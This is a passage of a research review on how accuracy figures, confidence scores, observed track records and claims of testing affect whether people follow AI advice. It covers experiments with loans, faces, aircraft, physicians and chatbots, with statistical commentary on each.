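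The confidence scores changed people's beliefs more than their behavior. Among people with the weaker model, high scores raised the estimated chance that a prediction was right by 7.2 points but had no reliable effect on switching. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the estimate by only 2.7 points but raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people saw the accuracy figure as a fact and the confidence score as the model's own opinion.

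After the feedback screen, the model's score on the first twenty dates had by far the largest effect. People who had seen a score of 95% switched 0.75 standard deviations more than people who had seen 55%. A stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% increased switching by 0.19 standard deviations, and confidence made no detectable difference. The observed scores were further apart than the stated ones (40 points against 30), but even per percentage point, the score on twenty dates had about three times the effect of the figure from "a large data set".

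The effect of the stated figure didn't fade as it had in the earlier study. Its effect on switching was 0.17 standard deviations before feedback, among people with the weaker model, and 0.19 afterwards across all groups. As in the earlier study, though, a high stated accuracy helped mainly when the model also had a high score. A claim of 90% accuracy had little effect when people had just seen the model fail nearly half the time.

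### Are twenty cases enough?

Rechkemmer and Yin say it may be irrational for people to give so much weight to the few cases they observe, and Yin and colleagues worry that people will abandon an accurate model after a bad start. Their concern is understandable. If a model got 450 of its 500 test cases right and then 16 of the next 20, its overall record is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. A user who treats the 20 new cases as the same kind as the test cases should barely lower their estimate from 90%.

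But the user doesn't know that they are more of the same. The tester may have exaggerated, or the figure may come from a different kind of case, and her own twenty cases are a check on that. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that the stated figure holds for her cases. Otherwise she thinks it is worthless, and that any accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The accuracy that she should expect after seeing the system work is then:

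| Stated accuracy | After 11 of 20 right | After 16 of 20 right | After 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 55% | 90% | 90% |

She should keep the stated figure when the score is roughly compatible with it and drop it almost completely when it isn't. A model that is really 90% accurate gets 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time, so that score is no reason to doubt the claim. It gets 11 or fewer right in about one of every 17,000 sets of 20. After a score of 11, the chance that the 90% claim holds falls from 95% to 2%.

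By this standard, people were right to disregard a claim of 90% accuracy after seeing the system score 55%. They probably gave too much weight to a score of 80%, which should barely have changed their belief in a claim of either 90% or 60%. This depends on how much the user trusted the claim beforehand. If she thought the 90% claim had only an even chance of being true, she should expect 86% accuracy after seeing the system get 16 of 20 right, a bit closer to the 80% she saw.

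The shrinking effect of the stated figure is still not clear proof of a mistake, because the screen also told people their own score. A participant who learns that she is right only 55% of the time should follow the model whether its expected accuracy is 61% or 90%, so the difference between the two claims no longer matters to her. The people who read 60%, scored higher than that themselves and then followed the model more look less sensible, because the model's expected accuracy had risen by just one point. Perhaps they had overestimated their own accuracy before they saw their score.

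Participants' own scores were uncertain too. If a participant gets 12 out of 20 right and the model gets 16, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 if their errors are independent, so the gap could easily be luck. She should still follow the model if those scores are all she knows, but results from a few more dates could change her mind.

The small sample misled people here because the researchers had arranged for it to. In the third speed-dating experiment and the one with confidence scores, a model that scored 55% on the first twenty dates got 80% of the next twenty right. People who stopped relying on it missed correct answers, but they had no way to know it would improve. In real use, a system that has just done badly on twenty typical cases is much more likely to be bad.

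Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations*, described an automated system as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable when it was actually 75% reliable. After 20 cases, a user would typically have seen the system get 15 right. A 90% reliable system would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so the inflated claim would already look doubtful. A 60% reliable system would get 15 or more right about 13% of the time, so a user would take longer to notice that the claim was too low than that it was too high.

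### When nobody adds up the score

The speed-dating studies made the system's record unusually easy to use. A screen showed participants the total, so they didn't have to notice or remember errors themselves. The accuracy they "observed" was therefore a second stated figure, from a smaller and more recent test. Two studies from 2026 show how much this help matters.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people thirty questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people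 changed their answer. The researchers gave participants no figure for the chatbot's accuracy, and they knew of no earlier study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied stated or observed accuracy.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the answers. The corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row had little apparent effect.

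The fifth question in those experiments was one that the student felt unsure about, which made persuasion easy. The third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, the chatbot talked 67% of them out of the right answer if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared when the system displayed an answer without an argument, although people followed it much less often. With feedback, a good record raised the rate from 6% to 25%.

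The 61% in the first experiment is hard to defend. A system that is right 90% of the time would get four questions in a row wrong only once in 10,000 tries, so even a user with a lot of faith in AI should have concluded that something was wrong with this one. The students did notice the errors, rating the always-wrong chatbot 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0 on a seven-point scale of how often it said incorrect things. Many still took the always-wrong chatbot's answer in the next conversation, perhaps because they had no confidence in their own and its argument sounded good.

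Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls with evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, a chatbot won 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. It won 90% after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. The rise from 83% to 90% could be due to chance. However, most of the answers the chatbot argued for in the first conversations were true, which may have made them easier to defend. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, puts the starting rate at 74%, so a good record probably helps somewhat.

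Without feedback, people followed the chatbot at about the same rate throughout the second experiment. This makes it a little less likely that the rise in the speed-dating study came from fatigue, though the tasks and session lengths were very different.

Real users often get no feedback, or get it late. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. An accuracy figure from someone who checked the answers would be most useful in these cases, because users can't work out the accuracy themselves.

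Even immediate feedback isn't always enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians online and asked them to decide whether to give each of 60 imaginary patients a new drug for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

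| | Drug works equally well for everyone (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" label | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Rated effectiveness out of 100, "high" and "low" label | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings of the drug were almost perfectly accurate for patients labeled "low" but too favorable for those labeled "high". One reason may be that their own choices distorted the evidence. They left only about three of the thirty "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. And because they treated more of the "high" patients, more of them recovered, about 19 compared with 14 in the "low" group. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought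 the labels were right.

Similarly, the AI's accuracy in the Newcomb game rose from 51% to 59% over five rounds because the players changed their behaviour, while its predictions stayed the same. When a user judges a system by its record, her own deference to the system may have partly produced that record.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, so about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug as far more effective for patients with the "high" label, and they thought it worked for both groups.

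The physicians had a harder task than the people in the other studies. A wrong answer to a physics question is plainly wrong, but no single recovery could show that a label was wrong. To find the error, the physicians had to remember and compare four recovery rates, for treated and untreated patients under each label. A screen showing the four rates might have helped them.

It's also unclear how much this pattern depended on the labels coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier in members of the public, using labels they didn't explicitly attribute to an AI. Neither experiment with physicians included a group that got the labels from another source. The physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability, 3.65 out of 5 on average, didn't predict how closely they followed its labels.

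Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been behaving reasonably. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. The instructions did not indicate whether anyone had tested the AI. The researchers suspect that the physicians assumed someone had and would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the system had been labeled "experimental".

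## Why understanding the figure is not enough

Most people in the first speed-dating experiment would have scored higher by always taking the model's answer, but reading how accurate it was did not persuade them to do so. Perhaps they didn't understand what the percentage meant. If that were the whole problem, developers could easily fix it by explaining the percentage better.

### Trains, vaccines and weather forecasts

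*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this idea with loan applications. For each of ten applications, participants read twelve facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether to grant the loan. They then saw an AI system's answer and decided again. They earned 10 pence for each correct decision.

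Of the 281 participants, 87 saw only the system's answers and 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The other 102 read the figure with an analogy comparing the system to something about as reliable: the punctuality of French trains, a five-day weather forecast, or the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid.

Neither the figure nor the analogies detectably changed how often people followed the system or how much they said they trusted it. Final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with an analogy, a drop too large to put down to chance. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. He and colleagues suspect that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, which made following it seem riskier than trusting themselves.

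People who were comfortable with numbers did no better. The quarter who rated their own numeracy highest switched in 39% of disagreements, and the lowest quarter switched in 41%. This comparison includes people who never saw the figure, but numeracy didn't predict reliance among those who saw an analogy either.

In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three analogies, each with a different set of four loans. They rated their familiarity with French train punctuality at 1.7 out of 6 and with weather forecasts at 5.1, but followed the system about equally often with both. Because everyone saw analogies, the experiment doesn't show whether an analogy works better than none.

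The evidence against poor comprehension as the explanation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers never tested whether anyone understood the figure. People familiar with their analogy said they understood the system better, but they could have been mistaken. Some of the analogies may also have confused people. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. Vaccine efficacy differs from accuracy, since 70% efficacy means that vaccinated people fall ill 70% less often than unvaccinated people. Explaining the 75% figure was also unlikely to have much effect, because Yin and colleagues had found that stating an accuracy of 70% had about the same effect as giving no figure.

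### Do people overrate their own skill?

He and colleagues propose that people understood the system's accuracy well enough but overestimated their own. In a pilot, 20 people who decided without advice were right on only 43% of the ten loans. People who knew their accuracy was that low should have taken the system's answer every time, but participants in the main experiment switched to it in only about four in ten disagreements.

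The researchers didn't ask participants to rate their own skill, so it is an inference that they overrated it. The researchers' choice of loans may also have encouraged overconfidence. The two practice loans were the easiest for the model, while several of the real ones were so misleading that people in the pilot got only 20% of the difficult cases right. Even a modest person expects to be right at least half the time on a yes-or-no question. Overconfidence also can't explain all the errors, since in about half of them the participant had agreed with the system when it was wrong.

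He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 people logic questions and compared their scores with their own estimates of those scores. People who overestimated themselves relied on the AI significantly less. A tutorial that gave the right answers and explained people's mistakes made their self-assessments much more accurate. But the overestimators' decisions improved only slightly, which could be chance, and people who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial. Perhaps they learned that they were better than they had thought and concluded that they were also better than the AI.

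Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar reluctance in 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. On their own, they got 37.0% of the puzzles right but rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5. After seeing the AI's answer, they still got only 49.8% right. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. Some of this reluctance is sensible, because people should keep answers they have good reason to be sure of.

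Professionals who know their own accuracy seem to gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. A reading counted as correct if it matched the view of a five-expert panel. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar skill, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy (by one standard deviation) gained about half a percentage point more from AI, roughly as much as the average gain.

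But in this analysis, radiologists counted as badly calibrated whether they overrated or underrated themselves. When Martin used a measure that separates overconfidence from underconfidence, the more overconfident radiologists still gained less, but the result could be due to chance. His findings are better evidence that self-knowledge helps than that overrating oneself is the usual problem.

People may also underrate the AI, as participants in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) did. This would have given them a reason to reject its advice even if they had judged themselves correctly.

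### Judging ages with and without the figures

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, gave some participants far more information than a percentage. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the hidden way an AI arrives at its answers.) They showed 377 people photographs of 160 faces, half of which belonged to people over 21, and asked them to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, an "AI Assistant" displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. More accurate estimates improved their chance of a $6 bonus.

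About half the participants received no information about the AI. The other 188 read that it was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the very best. They also read that it used only the photograph and that a leading research team in Zurich had developed the underlying software. With every recommendation, they also saw that the AI was right for 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

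The information made no detectable difference to accuracy. If an estimate above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time at first and 66.2% after seeing the AI's recommendation, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants left 79% of their estimates unchanged, often because the AI already agreed with them.

The information barely changed what people believed about the AI either:

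| | Actual accuracy | Average belief without information | Average belief with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| When the AI answered "over 21" | 73% | 65% | 71% |
| When the AI answered "under 21" | 80% | 58% | 62% |

Only the rise from 65% to 71% is too large to be chance, so the experiment is a weak test of whether beliefs about accuracy matter. People who thought the AI was more accurate did give its recommendations more weight. Kovach and colleagues found that the weight, which averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.034 higher for every 10 points of believed accuracy. But the information raised believed overall accuracy by only about one point, so its expected effect on the weight was close to zero. People also gave the AI 0.028 less weight for every 10 points of confidence in their own first estimates.

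The table does contain some evidence of poor comprehension. By the end, people who had read "76%" estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, either because they had forgotten the figure or did not believe it. Both groups also thought the AI's "over 21" answers were more reliable than its "under 21" answers, when the reverse was true. The AI recognised most people over 21, but it also classified 30% of the younger people as over 21. A participant could have worked out which answer was more reliable from the two rates by assuming equal numbers of older and younger people, but few would do that calculation while judging 160 faces.

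People also revised their estimates differently from the textbook calculation. Suppose a participant's own estimate is sound and the AI's errors are independent of hers. If she puts the chance that someone is over 21 at 45%, an "over 21" recommendation should raise it to about 69%. People who started between 40% and 50% moved by only 8 points on average. If she starts at 2.5%, the same recommendation should raise her estimate to about 7%, but people who started near 2.5% moved to 32%.

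So people changed their estimates too little when they were unsure and apparently too much when they were sure. The larger changes may be reasonable, because many people gave estimates close to 0 or 100% and were right much less often than those numbers implied. A simple rule fits the averages better than the textbook calculation. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI's answer matches theirs, and otherwise move about 56% of the way to 50%. Someone at 10% who sees "over 21" would move to about 32%. The pattern was much the same in both groups.

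Kovach and colleagues suggest that people who already know roughly how accurate an AI is overall may need different information, such as how reliable it is on the kind of case in front of them.

### What an average leaves out

Return to the doctor with a program that is 90% accurate. Suppose it is right on 98% of common cases but only 58% of the rarest fifth. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so the advertised figure is true. Suppose also that the doctor is right on 70% of both kinds of case, and that within each kind her errors are independent of the program's. For 1,000 X-rays, this gives:

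| | Common cases (800) | Rarest fifth (200) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 784 | 116 | 900 |
| Doctor is right on her own | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| They disagree | 246 | 94 | 340 |
| Program is right when they disagree | 95% | 37% | 79% |

A doctor who knows only the program's average accuracy, even if she understands it perfectly, should take the program's answer whenever they disagree. She'll get 900 cases right. If she also knew about the rare cases, she would keep her own answers there and get 924 right, 140 from her answers on the rare cases and 784 from the program's answers on the rest.

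Being more cautious in general wouldn't make up the difference, because the program is right in most of their disagreements. Of its 100 errors, 84 are in the rarest fifth, but she can't learn that from the 90% figure.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more specific figures help. Its 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000, and learned after each answer whether they were right. One group worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right in 80% of the cases. Some participants with the AI saw only its answers, while others also saw the 80% figure with an explanation of it, the AI's confidence in each answer, or its accuracy "for similar individuals".

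The researchers produced the last of these figures by training a second model on the first one's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and working hours, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for each group. Half of the AI's wrong answers in the experiment came with a suitably low confidence or accuracy figure, below 80%. The researchers chose the other half to have misleadingly high figures.

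The last three columns below show the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its answers:

| What people saw | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, case figure low | AI wrong, case figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and 80% figure | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

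People who saw the 80% figure followed the AI a little more whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for right answers was statistically significant. The case-level figures made people more selective. Their odds of following the AI when it was right about doubled, and they were much less likely to follow it when it was wrong and the figure was low. But a misleadingly high figure made them follow wrong answers more often than they would have with no figure.

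The gain in score was small. Only the two groups with case-level figures scored significantly higher than people working alone, who scored 78.0%. Their lead over the group with the 80% figure was two or three points, which could be due to chance. Still, they were the only groups to score above the AI's own 80%, which is what a person would have scored by following it every time.

More specific figures also need more data. In a test on 2,000 X-rays, the rarest fifth would contain 400, and the margin of error for that 58% would be about 5 points either way. In a test on 200, it would be about 16 points. The doctor also has to recognise that a case belongs to the group the AI reads less accurately, whether she learns about the weakness from a figure or from a warning in words.

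### Who can use the extra detail

More information can simply make people follow a system more. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, or judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. For some questions, they could watch any of four short videos about the AI's training data, its design, its accuracy on that type of question and the numbers behind its current answer. For other questions, they had to watch all four.

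When people had to watch the videos, they followed the AI's answers more often, both right and wrong. The increase was 8 percentage points for crowds and 4 points for animals, though the increase for animals could be due to chance. The accuracy figures in the videos ranged from 72% to 93%, but people who saw higher figures did not rely on the AI more than people who saw lower ones.

This looks worse than it was, because the researchers chose questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who reads that a system is 85% accurate has good reason to follow it more, and outside the experiment this would usually help her. It is harder to excuse people's failure to respond to the numbers themselves.

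Suresh and colleagues also tested everyone's knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning. Some of the AI's wrong answers came with numbers that suggested an error, such as very low probabilities for both animals. After watching the video about the numbers, people who knew more tended to reject these answers more often, while people who knew less tended to accept them more often, as though any explanation were reassuring. Most of these differences could have been due to chance. A clearer difference appeared among people with a moderate knowledge of machine learning. When they had to watch all the videos, those who were good at mathematics and logic coped significantly better with wrong answers than those who weren't. Without the videos, the two groups did about equally well.

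Case-level numbers don't help with every task. In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues showed some people the AI's probability for each possible answer. On the visual puzzles, this group scored highest, at 60.5%, but not significantly higher than people who saw only the AI's answer. On verbal logic questions, people shown the probabilities scored 47.0%, and people shown only the answer scored 48.5%. People who read an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, even though the AI's answers were right only 60% of the time.

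### How far each explanation goes

Poor comprehension explains little of why people fail to act on a plain percentage. Explaining the number did not help in the loan experiment, and numerate people made no better use of it. Comprehension matters more when the information is complicated, as with the AI's separate accuracy rates for people over and under 21, or the probabilities in the videos. A developer who replaces one average with a page of detailed statistics may therefore create a comprehension problem.

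Someone who overrates her own ability switches to the AI's answer too rarely (reliance loss), while someone who knows only the AI's average accuracy switches in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

Users can lose accuracy by overrating themselves or by not knowing when the system is likely to be wrong, and which matters more depends on how their accuracy compares with the system's. Suppose the doctor with the 90% program believes she is right 95% of the time but is actually right 70% of the time. She'll keep all her own answers and get 700 out of 1,000 right. Learning her true accuracy would help her get 200 more right, and learning about the rare cases would add only 24 more. The loan experiment was similar because people were much less accurate than the system. In the income experiment, people were right 78% of the time and the AI 80%, so even someone who didn't overrate themselves could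 gain only two percentage points by always following the AI. Any larger gain had to come from knowing when the AI was likely to be wrong.

The evidence about people overrating their own ability is mostly correlational, and correcting their self-assessments had mixed results. The most encouraging result is in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), where researchers helped some participants match their confidence to their accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was theirs or the AI's. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time, while the other participants' final answers did not beat the AI's. But the participants who got this help were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, so better use of the AI was only part of the reason.

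## Being told that a system was extensively tested

Many users read only that a system was "extensively tested" and never see an accuracy figure. This claim can be informative even without a result, because testing finds faults that developers can fix, and a system that did very badly might never reach users. Someone who reads it should therefore follow the system at least as often as someone who reads that testing is unfinished. Two experiments with pictures of aircraft examined whether people do this.

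### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds of 7 or 10 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

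After participants gave a first answer, they usually saw an identification from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their own. They read either that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

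With the stronger description, people changed their answer after AI advice more often, by 1.7 percentage points (margin of error about 0.8 points). People changed their answer in 23% of all rounds with advice, so this is a small effect, about one extra change for every sixty pieces of advice. Making the aircraft harder to identify had twice the effect.

These rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so they are lower than switch fractions would be. Advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts about half of people's first answers, however skilled they are. If people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, the description raised the switch fraction by about 3.4 points. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating task, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised it by 5.5 points. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but a description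 without a number doesn't seem to have a much weaker effect than a large difference in stated accuracy.

People also responded to how a human analyst was described. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that effect at 1.6 points in their regression, almost the same as for the AI. But they also report that people followed a fully tested analyst more than a fully tested AI, and an analyst still in training less than an AI still in training. This implies a larger effect for analysts, and it isn't clear how to reconcile that with the regression.

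The description mattered much less to people whose general trust in AI was below the median. Perhaps people who distrust AI also distrust what its makers say about it.

The effect also seems to have depended on skill. People who got all five practice aircraft right changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the tested AI and 16% after advice from the AI still in testing. People who did badly in practice changed their answer about equally often with either AI. This roughly fits the rule for taking an AI's answer, because the adviser's quality matters most to people who might do better without it.

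### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| Share of rounds in which people changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser "extensively" tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
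| Adviser still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| All advice, as given in the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| All advice, as given in the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after reading the stronger description, while the public's answers barely changed in response to it. These rates combine advice from AI and from human analysts, as the source of the advice made little difference in either group.

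The last two rows should match, but the rates in the summary statistics, which cover 2,072 rounds with advice for the cadets and 6,254 for the public, are about twice as high as those in the text. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison between the groups still holds, because the public switched 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as the cadets in both sets of figures. But the true effect of the description on cadets could be larger than the 3.9 points in the table, and none of these figures is a switch fraction.

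Kahn and colleagues also don't report a test of whether the description affected the cadets more than the public. A rough calculation suggests that it did. If the rates in the text cover all the rounds with advice, the effect was 3.6 points larger for the cadets, with a standard error of about 1.4. This assumes each person's ten rounds were independent, which they probably weren't. The public's 0.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it is barely compatible with the 1.7-point effect in the full survey and doesn't show that young people ignore claims about testing.

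### Wrong advice and right advice

The researchers then looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. They report that cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, while cadets rejected right advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

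The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 as cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they almost certainly include rounds in which the AI was right or agreed with the cadet. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds would give a total of about 519.

In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easy rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures better measure how often wrong advice misled people, and the cadets still did much better.

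The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful, because most of the "rejections" were probably cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times. But a cadet could reject that advice only if her first answer was wrong. That would have happened in only about 129 of those rounds if the cadets had been guessing, and in about 60 if they did as well as in practice. The same problem affects the public's figure, so neither figure is good evidence that people resisted correct advice.

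### Were the cadets right to respond?

The cadets gained nothing by paying attention to the description. The researchers had randomized whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively" tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing, and both were right about half the time. A cadet who was right 77% of the time, the average in practice, would have found the adviser right in only 23% of their disagreements. With hindsight, she should have ignored the advice, and the extra switching after the stronger description probably led the cadets to give up some right answers.

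They had no way to know this, though, and given what they had read, it was reasonable to follow the tested adviser more often.

The experiment shows that cadets took a claim about testing into account. It doesn't show that they were better calibrated than the public, as Kahn and colleagues describe them, because the two advisers did not differ in accuracy and the cadets' confidence therefore had no real difference to track. Whether it is a good habit to use such a claim, or an advertised accuracy figure, depends on how often makers of poor systems say the same thing.

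The public's small response also seems reasonable. They identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, so if they expected both advisers to beat a coin flip, they had a reason to follow both. The cadets were good enough at the task for the adviser's quality to matter. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect skill at identifying aircraft more than any training in how to use AI, especially since the most skilled people in the nine-country survey also responded to the description.

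Inattention is another possible explanation. The score of 52% was barely above chance, even though the task came with a guide to the features and had no time limit. Many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and people who click through a survey won't be influenced by a sentence about testing.

### Other differences between the groups

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to their education, but nobody assigned training at random, and the cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

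The nine-country results allow a rough estimate of how much two of these differences, sex and practice scores, matter. After AI advice, women changed their answers about 3.5 points more often than men, and each extra correct answer in practice lowered the rate by about 1.1 points. If the same effects held for the cadets and the public, sex would explain about 1 point of the 9-point gap in the summary statistics, and practice scores about 1.4. Most of the gap in overall switching would remain unexplained, though five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. These estimates also don't explain why the cadets responded more to the description.

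The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That may be true of the first answers, but reactions to an AI that is "still undergoing testing" could well have changed in three years, as more people used AI tools and saw them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the gap.

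Even if West Point's training did help, the result may not apply to other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets' answers also had no consequences, and they received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research suggests people become more cautious about algorithms when the stakes are higher, so an officer deciding whether to fire might want to know what the testing found.

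Both experiments also don't show which part of the description people responded to. The description combined testing with training, and "still being trained" may simply have suggested a beginner. Neither experiment had a group that received advice without a description, so the stronger claim could have raised reliance, the weaker one could have lowered it, or both.

### When the words make no difference

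In some settings, even much blunter descriptions have little effect. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, gave people a task in which a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second and they had to pick it from two options. Participants believed that an AI system would adjust the pace to their stress, as measured by electrodes on their fingers, but there was no AI. Some read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and was "reliable" and "safe". Others read that it had worsened earlier users' performance, made them more stressed, and was new, untested, "unreliable" and "risky".

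Both groups expected to do better with the system than without it. In an online replication with 95 people, the negative description again did not lower expectations. Participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't ask them to use something harmful, or may not have believed the description. The laboratory experiment's final sample was only 64 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured expectations and performance rather than reliance, since the system gave no advice to follow.

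Research on juries suggests that claims about testing may matter less when people have a lot of other information. In two experiments, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, varied whether mock jurors were told that a forensic method had been scientifically tested. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes both experiments. In the first, people read online trial summaries of about 700 words, involving either a bitemark or a fingerprint. They thought the evidence was stronger when told that scientists had validated the method, but this didn't change their verdicts. In the second, people watched a video of the fingerprint case, based on a transcript of about 7,500 words, and deliberated in groups. Being told about the testing made no detectable difference to how strong they thought the evidence was.

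The information about testing may have been harder to notice in the longer trial, or the jurors may have already been confident in fingerprints. In the aircraft experiments, the claim appeared on the same screen as the advice every time, so it probably influenced people more than a line in a product brochure would.

Mock jurors did consistently find the same evidence stronger when it came from a more experienced examiner, both online and in the realistic trial. Yet Koehler and colleagues point out that experience and credentials are a poor guide to accuracy.

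## Who vouches for the system

The mock jurors who favoured an experienced examiner judged the evidence partly by who vouched for it. People can also judge an AI system by its provenance, meaning who built, tested and approved it, and what data its developers used to train it.

A user can learn something different from who built a system, who tested it, who approved it, and what data it was trained on. If a doctor hears that a well-known company built her X-ray program, she can consider what she knows of its other products, though the company may never have made a medical device before. If she hears who tested the program, she can ask whether the tester wanted a good result. If she hears that an authority approved it, she knows that someone outside the company found the evidence good enough, though the authority may have read the company's results without running its own test. If she hears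 what data the program was trained on, she can guess which patients it will suit. A program trained on X-rays of adults may do badly on children, even if an authority approved it.

### When an endorsement is good evidence

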